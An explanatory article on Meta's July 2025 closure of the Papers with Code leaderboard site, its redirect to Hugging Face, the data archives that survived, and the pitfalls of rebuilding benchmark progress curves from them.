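# The closure of Papers with Code in 2025 and its redirection to Hugging Face

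## What was Papers with Code, and what did it record?

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and kept ranked tables of the results those papers reported. Meta, its owner since 2019, closed it in July 2025. Its address now leads to Trending Papers, a page of popular papers on the AI company Hugging Face's site, and the ranked tables are gone, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by the would-be successor Codesota.

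Machine learning researchers compare models by running them on the same benchmark, a fixed test that usually consists of a dataset and a scoring rule. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best result anyone has reported on a benchmark, and a leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores on it.

Without leaderboards, readers depend on the comparisons each paper includes, and those vary a lot. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) cites ten papers on language modeling submitted to one conference, ICLR 2018. Each compared its new model with earlier ones using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and the best earlier score differed by more than 50 points between papers. Reading every paper was also impractical. Over 33,000 machine learning papers appeared in 2019 on arXiv, the free server where most of the field posts its work, and the number had been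 growing by about half each year since 2015.

### One row of one leaderboard

Three labels identify a leaderboard: the task, the dataset and the metric. Kabongo, D’Souza and Auer (2021), in *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, give the example of language modeling (the task) on Penn Treebank (a collection of English text) by test perplexity (the metric). Another well-known case is image classification on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, by top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy gives a model credit if the right label is among its five best guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess.

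This is the first row of the top-5 table, as it stands in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a later site that took its data from an archive of the original:

| Model | Top-5 accuracy | Paper | Date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-CoSwin-H | 99.02 | Florence: A New Foundation Model for Computer Vision | 2021-11-22 | link |

The ranking depends on the metric. In the top-1 version of the table, which survives in OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet*, Florence-CoSwin-H comes ninth with 90.05%, and CoCa, a model from May 2022, leads with 91.0%. CoCa is missing from the top-5 table because its entry has no top-5 score. The phrase "the state of the art on ImageNet" is therefore incomplete without a metric, and even with one it means the best result that somebody had entered.

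The site's pages used a nested file format, which the team documented in *sota extractor*, its software for collecting results tables. A task can contain subtasks and datasets, and each dataset has a table of results. Each row has fields for the model's name; the paper's title, web address and date; links to code and to trained model files; and the scores.

All of this is machine-readable, and researchers soon made use of that. Kabongo and colleagues downloaded the data in May 2021 to train software on it and ended up with 5,361 papers. On average, each paper had results on about four leaderboards, and one had results on 54. They then removed every leaderboard with fewer than five papers, which left 1,302 papers, about a quarter, with no leaderboard. A good part of the record was therefore made up of small leaderboards on subjects that few people worked on.

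### How a result reached the site

The team started with results that other people had already compiled. Its software, *sota extractor*, gathered tables published under free licenses, including NLP-progress, a hand-made collection of results on language tasks, and a set of results that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had annotated for a report. The software also copied the official rankings for individual benchmarks, such as SQuAD for question answering and Cityscapes for street scenes.

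Tian (2019), in *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features*, reported that by February 2019 most of the data came from the site's own annotation team, which had manually sorted more than 1,600 arXiv abstracts from the last three months of 2018. Tian also described everything on the site as "editable and versioned", like a wiki, where visitors can change an entry and the older version stays on file.

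Visitors changed entries on Papers with Code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that authors could submit their own results and third parties could submit other people's. In its first newsletter, Papers with Code (2020) thanked six users by name, and "hundreds of other contributors", for adding tasks, methods, results and code links.

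Kardas and colleagues called copying numbers out of PDFs "laborious and error-prone", so they built AxCell, a program that finds results in a paper's tables. Both founders of the site, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, were co-authors.

AxCell starts from a paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting file that authors upload to arXiv, which was available for over 90% of the papers. It first sorts the tables into those with main results, those with ablations (comparisons between variants of the paper's own method), and irrelevant ones. It then labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, someone else's model, or something else. To choose a label, it finds the cell's text in the body of the paper and uses the surrounding words, masking the term itself so that the program cannot memorize famous names.

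Then comes the harder part, deciding which leaderboard a number belongs to. For each number, AxCell collects pieces of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_M$ from the row and column, the caption, the passages that mention the table, the abstract and the full text. Write $E$ for all the evidence together and $y_k$ for the proposition that the number belongs to leaderboard $k$. The program estimates

$$P(y_k \mid E) \propto P(y_k)\prod_{j=1}^{M} P(e_j \mid y_k)$$

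This method is called naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent. A word that could refer to many datasets counts for less than a word that could refer to only one. Finally, AxCell discards results from other people's models and matches that score too low, and keeps the paper's best result for each leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell against entries that human annotators had made on Papers with Code. Of the complete records AxCell produced (task, dataset, metric and score), 37.4% were right, and it found 23.2% of the records that the annotators had entered. On a smaller test set, its combined score for precision and recall was 25.8, against 7.5 for the best earlier system. Despite this improvement, AxCell made too many errors to fill the tables without human checks.

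The site instead used AxCell to assist users. A user pointed to a cell in a paper's table, AxCell proposed the five likeliest leaderboards, and the user picked one. AxCell was much better at this narrower task. With word lists prepared by hand and the table's cells already labeled correctly, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of results in speech recognition and 97% in semantic segmentation (marking which pixels of an image belong to which object). The original paper's term, "semi-automated", is more accurate than "automatic extraction", the term López-Moreno and colleagues use. The program could also match results only to existing leaderboards, so a person had to add each new benchmark first.

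### What counted, and what nobody reran

A result only had to appear in a paper to be listed in a table. The model could be hosted anywhere, or not be publicly available at all. Despite the site's name, some entries in the ImageNet table have no code, such as OmniVec2, at 89.3%. A 2025 blog post from the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database of research findings at the German national library of science and technology, cites this openness as one reason the site grew so fast. The post is collected on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page.

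The scores were claims that contributors copied from papers, and the site did not run the models again to check them. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), a survey of 1,045 leaderboards for foundation models (large general-purpose models), found that those on Papers with Code lacked the standardized submission channels that help keep results comparable. It also found that they consistently gave each model's provenance, so readers could go back to the source. But in the top-5 table on Papers With Code 2, four older networks, including AlexNet, have a score but no paper, date or code.

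I think comparability is the more serious problem for anyone who reads a leaderboard as a ranking of methods. The ImageNet table, for example, lists a network named MaxViT-B three times at the same image resolution. The plain entry has 86.7%, the one marked "21K" (for a larger version of ImageNet) has 88.38%, and the one marked "JFT" (for a private Google image collection) has 88.82%. All three use the same design and the higher scores come from the training data, but a reader who looks only at rank would take them for three steps of progress in computer vision.

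The records also contained ordinary mistakes. The issue lists indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects, include complaints about papers missing from particular leaderboards and about models with conflicting results.

The Papers with Code team also built a separate service, sotabench, to check scores by running the models. According to Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench*, a researcher wrote a small file specifying how to run a model on given test data, and the service then ran the model after every change to the main version of its code. It compared the result with the score the authors had claimed, allowing for a small margin of error. This required work from the researcher and could cover only models with open code, whereas a table of copied scores can include any published result, even if its authors have long since moved on.

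The copied scores were good enough for many purposes. Byerly and colleagues based a review of image classification on the site's top 40 ImageNet results, which came from 22 papers. They called the site "the best known record" of the state of the art in deep learning.

### From a start-up to Facebook

Stojnic and Taylor launched the site in 2018, according to Coursera's *Papers with Code*. Stojnic ran a small company, Atlas ML, and the site's stated mission, quoted in KDnuggets' *State of the art in AI and Machine Learning* (2019), was "to create a free and open resource" of papers, code and evaluation tables. Tian counted more than 500 leaderboards in February 2019. When the founders announced at the end of that year that they were joining Facebook, they reported over 1,500 leaderboards and more than 18,000 papers. The number of leaderboards kept growing for years, and *LEGOBench* (2024),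 a test for programs that generate leaderboards, drew on 11,470 of them.

Papers with Code joined Facebook AI, the research arm of the company now named Meta, in December 2019. The founders promised that it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource" and that its services would not change. "We're committed to the independence of this platform," Stojnic wrote, as quoted by the International Business Times. López-Moreno and colleagues now cite these assurances, made in a blog post, as a warning that a corporate sponsor cannot guarantee that a scholarly resource will last.

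The new owner's backing seems to have helped at first. In the online discussion *Reviving Papers with Code*, a commenter with the username jeffreysmith, who claims to have handled the acquisition and managed the team afterwards, recalls that AI research was "frustratingly inefficient" before the founders brought some order to it. In April 2020 the site introduced a checklist of what a paper's code should include, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, made it part of its submission process that year, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020).

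In October 2020, Papers with Code partnered with arXiv to add a Code tab to papers' abstract pages. The tab showed the authors' own code, if there was any, and versions written by other people, according to an arXiv announcement kept by the Open Access Tracking Project (2020). VentureBeat cited an industry assessment from the same month which found that only 15% of papers came with code. In December the tab spread to every field on arXiv, and many arXiv readers were now using Papers with Code without visiting its site. The team also opened sister sites for physics, mathematics, astronomy, statistics and computer science. Papers with Code was tracking over 600,000 papers by then, according to the announcement reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2020).

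The founders had also made the data free to copy. Its CC BY-SA license lets anyone reuse and republish it, even for profit, if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. From early 2019 the team kept a page on the code-hosting site GitHub with links to downloadable data dumps, each a full copy of part of the database. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers with code datasets* preserves the text of that page, which lists five dumps: papers with their abstracts, links between papers and code, evaluation tables (the leaderboards), methods, and datasets. The team regenerated them daily.

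The GitHub page, however, held only links to the files, which were on the site's own servers under paperswithcode.com. Anyone had the right to keep a copy but had to download it while those servers were still running.

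## How did the site close, and how did its users respond?

At least a month before Meta closed Papers with Code, a user of Reddit's *r/MachineLearning* forum reported that spam had replaced all the text on the site. The user had gone there to look up papers on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labeled images. The thread was titled "Paperswithcode has been compromised" and included archived copies of eight pages as evidence. The surviving copy of the thread dates from 25 June 2025, so the spam had appeared by then.

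Visitors could edit the site's pages, so a spammer might have used the ordinary editing form. The word "compromised", which suggests a break-in, may therefore be wrong. If so, the spam suggests that nobody was watching the site closely. Older versions of each page were supposed to be saved, so a moderator could have restored the text. The thread doesn't show how the spam got in or how long it stayed up.

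The site also had outages. A GitHub user, aljohaniabeer, opened an issue (a public message to a project's maintainers) reporting that the site had been down for several days with a "502 Bad Gateway" error. A web server gives this error when it can't get a usable reply from another machine behind it. The cause is usually a fault, so people who saw the error had reason to expect the site to return. The user thanked the team for its "incredible work" and asked when the site would be back. The surviving copy of the issue has no date or reply.

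On 26 July, people found that the site's address opened the project's GitHub page instead, according to *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* (cqsyf, 2025), a post on a forum for computer scientists. The post quotes a user of the Chinese platform WeChat who had tried to look up a paper's code that morning: "I thought I mistyped the URL." Old bookmarks also led to GitHub, and the search function and leaderboards had disappeared. Without an official notice, cqsyf could not tell whether this was a technical fault or a planned closure.

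### Two redirects and one announcement

Later accounts agree that Meta closed the site and that Hugging Face then took on the job of replacing it, but they disagree about the dates. These accounts include the Open Research Knowledge Graph's blog post on home.social, CodeSOTA's history *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), and an article by the online course provider Coursera.

| Account | Site closed | Where the address led | Hugging Face's announcement |
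|---|---|---|---|
| cqsyf | Change noticed on 26 July 2025 | GitHub | Not mentioned |
| Open Research Knowledge Graph, on home.social | "Earlier this year" (2025) | GitHub | About a month after the site disappeared |
| CodeSOTA | 24–25 July 2025 | Trending Papers, "within days" | Not mentioned |
| Coursera | 24 July 2025 | Trending Papers | 25 July 2025 |

The closing date is fairly firm. Coursera's editors cite CodeSOTA for it, so those two rows count as one source. CodeSOTA credits an archived banner from the site and "community tracking". The forum post is independent of both, and its timing fits the date, since users would take a day or two to notice the closure.

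The date of the announcement is less certain. According to Coursera, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, announced a partnership with Meta to replace Papers with Code the day after the site closed. The Open Research Knowledge Graph paper describes a LinkedIn post about a month later that named Meta and Papers with Code as partners in building a successor. These could be two different posts, with the news reaching LinkedIn late. Or the paper may be counting from late June, when the site was already failing, but this fits poorly with its own account, in which the site disappeared and began redirecting to GitHub at the same time. Chaumond's post is the better guide to when the news first came out, because Coursera names its author and day. Even by that date, users learned of the plan only after the site had closed.

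The two redirects are easier to reconcile, because the address led first to GitHub and later to Trending Papers. CodeSOTA leaves out the GitHub stage, so its "within days" may understate how long the move to Trending Papers took. One member of the computer science forum replied to cqsyf, at some later point, that the redirect was "still the same". The second redirect came after 26 July 2025 and before 22 April 2026, the date on CodeSOTA's history, but its exact date is uncertain.

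Someone still had access to the project's GitHub account during part of this time. The Papers with Code account page shows an update to the data repository on 8 September 2025, more than six weeks after the closure. The page doesn't show what changed, and an automated job may have made the update. Still, the team could have used the account to post a short explanation for the people the redirect was sending there.

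### Why did Meta close it?

No public explanation from Meta has surfaced. The closest thing to an inside account came in June 2026, almost a year after the closure, from Jeff Smith, who described himself as the team's former manager. In the online discussion *Reviving Papers with Code*, he called it "super sad" to see the company abandon the site's original mission and "let the original community resource rot".

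Smith described neglect but gave no reason for it. He didn't say how long he stayed with the team, so he may not have been there for the site's last years, but his description fits the spam and the unanswered messages. In the same discussion Niels Rogge, the Hugging Face engineer behind the 2026 revival, wrote that the site was "no longer maintained after its acquisition by Meta". Taken literally, this puts the decline too early, because the arXiv partnership and most of the growth in leaderboards came after the acquisition, and Smith remembered "good times" under the new owner.

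There are two guesses about why Meta closed the site, but no figures or statements from the company support either. The obvious one is cost, since checking thousands of tables for errors and spam takes people, and Meta may have decided that a service with so little commercial value wasn't worth the staff. The other is that Meta saw Hugging Face as a more natural home. Smith recalled that the team "always talked about how PwC related to HF", and he found it somewhat poetic that Papers with Code ended up there, but those conversations took place years earlier and don't explain the decision in 2025.

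In a post on home.social, the Open Research Knowledge Graph cited the closure as an example of how benchmarks kept only on commercial platforms are exposed to "corporate decisions, shifting business models, or sudden shutdowns". The warning is reasonable whatever Meta's reason was, though the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a publicly funded service, was asking researchers to contribute their results to it instead.

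### Was the 2019 promise broken?

The founders committed to keeping the site neutral, open and free, but never said for how long. CodeSOTA says the commitment held "for five and a half years", which implies that the closure broke it.

Meta could answer that it kept to the wording. Papers with Code never began to charge, and its license let anyone copy the data and start again elsewhere, as several people soon did. Promising how a service will run is also different from promising to run it forever, which few companies would do. The founders' other assurance, that the site's services would not change, is harder to reconcile with shutting them all down. But it too came in an announcement about a change of owner, so most readers would have taken it to mean that the takeover itself would change nothing.

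The stronger complaint is about how Meta ended the site. People had contributed to Papers with Code for years, unpaid, on the understanding that it was a shared resource. A few weeks' warning would have taken Meta very little effort and would have let them save their work and make other plans. The neglect also matters, because a dataset page full of spam is of little use even if it is free. Meta arguably kept its promise as worded, but it fell well short of what contributors could fairly expect.

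### How users took it

Many users first tried to find out what had happened. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* preserves the GitHub issues from this period, including one titled "a significant change?" and another titled with just the site's address. Later issues were titled "Bring back the website" and "Rebuild a new Open Paper With Code". One researcher was still asking the team to add a piece of work. Another user asked the team to mark the repository as archived if it was inactive, and to add a note if the project was "in SUNSET".

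Some users soon gave up waiting. hemangjoshi37a, who had opened the issue "Bring back the website", later invited others to collaborate on an open-source alternative, and another user announced a second one. All of these issues, along with two spam posts, were still open about half a year later.

Some of the missing material was contributors' own work. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Arnaud asked where his datasets had gone, including some from Bacteria Biotope, a challenge in a 2019 series of shared tasks on biomedical text. He understood that Hugging Face had absorbed the old site, but he couldn't find them there. Nobody had told him about the shutdown, or whether his data had been moved or deleted, and he wondered if he should upload everything again.

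The one person who answered Arnaud called the situation "quite complicated", could not explain it, and sent him to Hugging Face's channel on Discord, a chat service. He found a single thread there, "Killing Paperswithcode", but nobody else seemed to know what had happened either. The participants had moved on to backing up the data, and copies are now in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*. Arnaud was puzzled that neither company had announced anything, though he admitted he might have missed it. He probably had, if Chaumond's post came out on 25 July. But he was a contributor who had looked on Hugging Face's own forum and chat server, and he still hadn't found it. An email to the people whose work was on the site would have been a better way to tell them.

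Trending Papers satisfied some users. One participant in *Reviving Papers with Code* had used it as an alternative since the closure and worried about how the revival would affect it. Another had assumed that Hugging Face had bought Papers with Code, since "that's where the domain points to".

Other users needed more than a page of popular papers. Marcin Dulak, who posts as marcindulak, had followed the old site through a web feed, which sends subscribers each new entry automatically. When the feed disappeared, he asked on GitHub for a new one. About a year later he built his own, which searches arXiv papers for links to code-hosting sites. He didn't see the point of "trending" for scientific papers and wanted every paper with code in his field, including those few people had noticed.

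People who compared models mainly missed the leaderboards. A commenter who works with object detection, the task of finding and labeling objects in an image, complained that "everyone claims SOTA" (state of the art), so the only way to learn which model is best is to test them all by hand. The site's founders had set out to solve a similar problem in 2018. The commenter added that object detection models should be easier to compare than language models because their results are easier to measure.

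It is hard to judge how many researchers felt the loss this strongly, because the people who comment on a revival are mostly those who missed the original. cqsyf was surprised at how few users had complained on GitHub, which could mean that interest in the site had already faded, or only that most users didn't know where to complain. The forum post drew three replies but about 6,700 views.

The commenter who thought Hugging Face had bought the site was a "huge fan" and glad to see it revived, but remembered how hard it had been to find papers there. Another commenter blamed academic conferences for making such a site necessary and argued that they should reject papers without code before review. That would make code easier to find, but somebody would still have to collect the scores. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) described the first week of the revival, and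 a reader replied, "Really missed paperswithcode when it was gone."

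## What data was saved, and what did researchers and forecasters lose?

Nearly everything Papers with Code offered for download survived the closure. The main copy is pwc-archive, an account on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's platform for models and datasets. The account's members include Niels Rogge, who later began the revival. Its files are "from the end of July" 2025, according to its README. Five datasets contain about 576,000 papers with their abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 datasets, 8,730 methods, and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables, which include the leaderboards. A sixth repository, named "files", has previews turned off and probably contains the original compressed dumps. It keeps the old data's CC BY-SA license, according to Hugging Face.

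Coursera sends readers to the GitHub repository for the raw data, but the repository is a poor copy because it held only links to the site's own servers. In April 2025 it was 2.93 kilobytes, and its contents had not changed since October 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode-data*. The update of 8 September 2025 may have changed where the links led, but it added no new results. A later copy of the page still has the sentence "At the moment, data is regenerated daily."

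The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG) also has an older, smaller copy, which CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) lists as "2021-era imports". It probably came from the May 2021 download that Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer used in *ORKG-Leaderboards* (2023) to train software that suggests entries for the ORKG's benchmark pages. People then check the suggestions. *ORKG-Leaderboards* doesn't describe copying all the leaderboards across, so the ORKG probably has only part of the old record.

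### When did the record stop?

The newest preprints in Papers With Code 2's copy of the archive date from 22 July 2025. Only four papers have that date, compared with at least ten from the day before, so Papers with Code seems to have stopped adding papers around 22 July, two days before it closed. The end-of-July date on the files may be when someone downloaded them, or the servers may have kept producing dumps with nothing new.

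Five papers in the same list have dates in September and October 2025. Most of these are the dates of conferences or journal issues, so they don't show that anyone was still updating the site. The saved data also includes a paper called "xx", by "x", dated 22 December 2222, at the top of the list. It is either a test entry or leftover vandalism.

### Why do the totals differ?

Published counts of what the site held vary widely. The largest leaderboard count comes from *The original data of paperswithcode*, in which GitHub user linxid announced a collection of "almost all the original data" and promised to release it within a week.

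| Count | Papers | Leaderboards | Datasets | Links to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linxid | 575,748 | 11,745 | not given | 241,943 "implementations" |
| Hugging Face (pwc-archive) | about 576,000 | 2,250 rows of tables | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Papers With Code 2 | 575,626 | not given | not given | not given |
| CodeSOTA | 79,817 | 9,327 | 5,628 | 79,817 |

The evaluation tables' 2,250 rows are compatible with the count of 11,745 leaderboards, because each row is a task with everything nested under it. If both counts describe the same data, the average row has about five leaderboards.

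The number of leaderboards in a row also depends on what the counter treats as one leaderboard. Papers With Code 2's *ImageNet (1-shot)* has a long list of related benchmarks, in which ImageNet appears nine times under image classification alone, once for each metric. Two of those metrics, "Number of Params" and "Number of params", differ only in a capital letter. Some tables also seem to appear under several tasks. ImageNet Detection, scored by mean average precision (the usual measure for finding objects in images), is listed under object detection, 2D object detection, 2D classification, "3D" and "16k". Counting pairs of task and dataset gives a lower total than counting every metric, and removing duplicates lowers it further.

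CodeSOTA gives 79,817 as the number of papers in one place and as the number of links between papers and code in another, so the figure may cover only papers that had code. It also labels its totals "Peak", but its count of 9,327 leaderboards is lower than the 11,470 that *LEGOBench* had already drawn on in 2024. Unless the two counted differently, CodeSOTA's count comes from an earlier date. pwc-archive and linxid are better guides to the site's final state, and they agree closely on the number of papers.

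### Is the loss "not fully recoverable"?

López-Moreno and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the closure caused a loss of information that is "not fully recoverable". The losses they listed were historical benchmark tables, links between papers and independent code, datasets with their benchmarks, and leaderboards for each task. Third parties had contributed many entries, they wrote, and "therefore these links were not preserved".

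The archive contradicts most of this. It has a file for every kind of record on their list and also includes links to independent code. In Hugging Face's *links between paper and code*, each row has columns for whether the code is official, whether the paper mentions the code, and whether the code's page mentions the paper. One row links a paper about Odyssey, a program that simulates light near a rotating black hole, to code by a user called LeonGeiger. The row marks the code as unofficial and not mentioned in the paper. López-Moreno and colleagues thought links of this kind had disappeared. One row can't prove that every such link survived, but the table has 300,000 rows and a column for identifying unofficial code.

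Their claim is right if "historical benchmark tables" has the narrower meaning of the tables as they stood on earlier dates. The site kept old versions of its pages, but the dumps contain only the latest version of each. The archive's own history doesn't supply the earlier versions either, since the history of the *methods* table on Hugging Face shows only two changes, both made by one contributor when he uploaded it.

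This matters because people did damage the record. In an issue title listed in Ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode-data issues and pull requests*, a user reported that somebody had "maliciously deleted" the results for object detection on COCO, a widely used set of photographs. Another user asked, "Can I know who edit my entries?" The COCO issue was closed after two comments, so the team may have restored the table. With only the final version, a researcher can't check whether anything else was deleted the same way.

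The dumps also contain addresses that no longer work, since every row in the table of code links begins with the paper's old page on paperswithcode.com. The other columns give the paper's arXiv number and the address of the code, so the links are still usable as long as the code stays online. People whose software fetched data directly from the site have had to rewrite it for other sources. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) lists six addresses that used to return papers, datasets, results, methods, trending papers and the best score for each benchmark.

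The largest gap is everything published since July 2025. No archive could have saved those results, because nobody had entered them.

### How to rebuild a progress curve

The evaluation tables can still show how quickly scores on a benchmark rose. Suppose result $i$ has score $x_i$ and date $d_i$. The state of the art at time $t$ is the best score up to that date:

$$S(t) = \max\{x_i : d_i \le t\}$$

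To compute it, sort the results by date and keep a running record of the highest score. Here are five results for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, taken from the copy of the table on OpenCodePapers:

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Best so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 32x48d | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 11 November 2019 | NoisyStudent (EfficientNet-L2) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| 24 December 2019 | BiT-L | 87.54 | 88.4 |
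| 23 March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels (EfficientNet-L2) | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 4 May 2022 | CoCa (finetuned) | 91.0 | 91.0 |

BiT-L scored lower than NoisyStudent, so the curve stays flat in December 2019. The best score rose by 4.6 points over the whole period of just under three years. Since accuracy can't go above 100%, the error rate is often more informative. It fell from 13.6% to 9.0%, or by about a third.

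For metrics where lower is better, such as perplexity, the curve takes the minimum instead. Some columns shouldn't become progress curves. For example, the highest "number of params" so far only shows how large the models had become.

The full file takes more care to use than five rows do. One issue listed on Ecosyste.ms is titled "Infinite loops in evaluation-tables.json", so a program that follows tasks into their subtasks should track which ones it has already visited. Other issue titles mention duplicate tasks, ambiguous metric names and a wrong date. Anyone using the file has to resolve these problems before comparing scores.

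### What bends the curve

Removing a result from a table can lower the best score to date or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so an incomplete table can make progress look later than it was. In the five rows above, the best score doesn't improve for 25 months after Meta Pseudo Labels, until CoCa raises it by 0.8 points. The full table also includes Model soups (BASIC-L), which reached 90.98% on 10 March 2022. With that row added, the period without improvement falls to just under two years, and CoCa's gain shrinks to 0.02 points.

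The full table on OpenCodePapers also has gaps. Byerly and colleagues, who based their review on the Papers with Code ImageNet ranking, list scores of 90.45% from *Scaling Vision Transformers* and 90.35% from *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*. The OpenCodePapers copy has neither score. It includes the second paper, dated 10 June 2021, but with a best result of 88.36%. Restoring the 90.35% score would end the flat stretch after less than 15 months. Somebody may have removed these results before Papers with Code closed, or OpenCodePapers may have lost them while copying.

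Copying seems to have introduced some errors. OpenCodePapers has no score for a model named MambaVision-L2, while HyperAI's *Image Classification On Imagenet*, another copy of the table, gives 85.3%. The top-5 table on Papers With Code 2 leaves out FixResNeXt's 98.0% from June 2019, so a curve of the best scores drawn from it stays at 96.2% until BiT-L's 98.46% six months later. In the OpenCodePapers copy, the FixResNeXt score has a percent sign and the other leading top-5 scores don't, so a program expecting plain numbers could have skipped it. Comparing at least two copies and checking the record scores against the original papers would help catch such errors.

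Missing dates do even more damage. The four undated networks in the top-5 table range from AlexNet (84.6%), which turned the field toward deep learning in 2012, to Inception V3 (94.4%). A program that drops undated rows will miss this progress of almost ten points and start the curve in November 2016, at 94.7%.

Wrong dates can also move a record by years. CodeSOTA's *image-classification* lists 2025 beside CoCa's 91.0%, although the paper came out in May 2022. The year may be when CodeSOTA added the result, but a reader who took it for the year of publication would conclude that computer vision reached 91% three years later than it did.

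Even in a complete and correctly dated curve, extra training data can pass for a better design, as it did with MaxViT-B. The OpenCodePapers table has several entries for CAFormer-B36, a network from October 2022, which show how large the effect can be:

| Training data | Image resolution | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 384 | 86.4 |
| With the larger ImageNet-21K | 384 | 88.1 |
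| With the larger ImageNet-21K | 224 | 87.4 |

Extra training data added 1.7 points, more than twice the record's rise between March 2020 and May 2022. Larger images added another 0.7 points. Higher resolution added a full point for AIMv2-3B, a 2024 model. A rising curve therefore shows that the best available system has improved, but it is poor evidence of progress in methods.

Researchers can't rely on the extra-data column in Papers With Code 2's top-5 table to separate out the models that used extra data. The column has "No" for BiT-L, which Google trained on its private JFT images, and "Yes" for VGG, which was trained only on ImageNet's own training images.

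Changes to the test itself are easier to handle, because the site usually gave a changed test its own name. ImageNet ReaL, which has corrected labels, and ImageNet V2, which has new photographs, have separate tables. But scores on a new version can't continue the old version's curve, so each new version starts a new, shorter one.

### Research that used the data

Some researchers used the tables mainly as training examples. Kabongo and colleagues wanted software that could identify which leaderboards a paper belonged to. Paying experts to label thousands of papers would have been slow and expensive, so they used the labels the site's contributors had already entered. Their 2023 corpus has over 4,000 papers and 1,548 combinations of task, dataset and metric.

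The software first cuts each paper down to the parts most likely to name a benchmark: the title, the abstract, the first lines about the experimental setup, and the tables with their captions. It then pairs this text with a possible label, such as language modeling on WikiText-2 measured by validation perplexity, and a language model predicts whether the label fits the paper. The true examples came from Papers with Code, and Kabongo and colleagues made false ones by attaching random labels from other papers.

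They tried four language models, and the best, XLNet, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 93%, more than 20 points ahead of earlier systems. The answers used for testing also came from Papers with Code, so the score measures how well the software agreed with the site's contributors. If the contributors had overlooked one of a paper's leaderboards, finding it would count as an error.

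A program like this can do only part of the volunteers' job. It finds the right leaderboard but doesn't extract the score, which a progress curve needs. It also needs a list of possible labels, and the site has supplied no new ones since July 2025, so labels for later benchmarks have to come from somewhere else.

### What forecasters lost

Forecasters can use a benchmark record to extend a past trend into the future, or to settle a question once its date has passed.

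The archive still supports the first use, subject to all the problems described above. Those problems matter more to forecasters than to historians, because an error in the last stretch of a curve carries over into the prediction. For example, a forecaster working in late 2021 from the OpenCodePapers copy would have seen no progress on ImageNet after Meta Pseudo Labels in March 2020, and might have concluded that the benchmark was close to its limit. With the missing results from June 2021 restored, the record was still rising slowly. Whole benchmarks could also be missing. One issue title on Ecosyste.ms reports that the evaluation tables lacked MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge for language models. The issue was later closed, but anyone who downloaded the file before then would have had no MMLU trend to extend.

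Settling questions is more difficult, and the exact wording matters. Forecasters can use the final dump to settle, reasonably well, a question about the best ImageNet score published by 30 June 2025. But the dump may give the wrong answer to a question about what the Papers with Code leaderboard showed on that day, because its rows have the date of the paper, not the date on which somebody entered the result, and the two could be months apart. Only a copy of the leaderboard made at the time would settle that question. The corpus that Kabongo and colleagues published doesn't help even for May 2021, since it pairs papers with leaderboards and leaves out the scores.

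Nobody can use the archive to answer either kind of question for dates after July 2025. Somebody would have to search the papers published since then, decide which results are comparable and copy out the scores, as the site's contributors used to do. People who had bet on different outcomes would also have to agree on who should do this work.

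## What has replaced it, and how much of the record is kept up?

Trending Papers, the official successor, lists popular papers with links to their code on GitHub, but it has no tables of scores, so readers can't use it to look up the best result on a dataset such as Cityscapes. According to Coursera, Hugging Face also had no explanations of methods, no hierarchy of tasks and no organization by dataset in spring 2026.

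### Leaderboards on the Hugging Face Hub

Hugging Face keeps its leaderboards on the Hub. One of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranked open language models, but Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now describes it in the past tense. The closest thing to Papers with Code's old tables is a system that lets a benchmark's dataset page host a leaderboard. Hugging Face announced it in *Community Evals* in February 2026.

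Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder that holds its files and their history. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains how a score gets from there to a leaderboard. Somebody adds a short text file to the repository with the benchmark, the score and, optionally, a date, a source and notes on the setup. The Hub gathers these files from all models and ranks the scores on the benchmark's page. Anyone can open a request to add a score to someone else's model, and the score appears at once with a "community" badge. The model's author can remove it by closing the request, and the benchmark's maintainers can hide a model if they dispute its results.

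A method that exists only in a paper has no repository to hold its score, so OmniVec2, the ImageNet entry without code, would have no place on the Hub. The same is usually true of commercial models whose makers keep the files private. Hugging Face also has to approve each new benchmark. By 22 October 2026 it had 49 official benchmarks, five of them without results, according to Blanco's *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (2026).

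The dates on the scores can mislead anyone drawing a progress curve. They show when the test was run or, if no test date was entered, when the score was uploaded. A 2024 model's score from a test in late 2026 will look like a 2026 result.

### Has anyone checked the scores?

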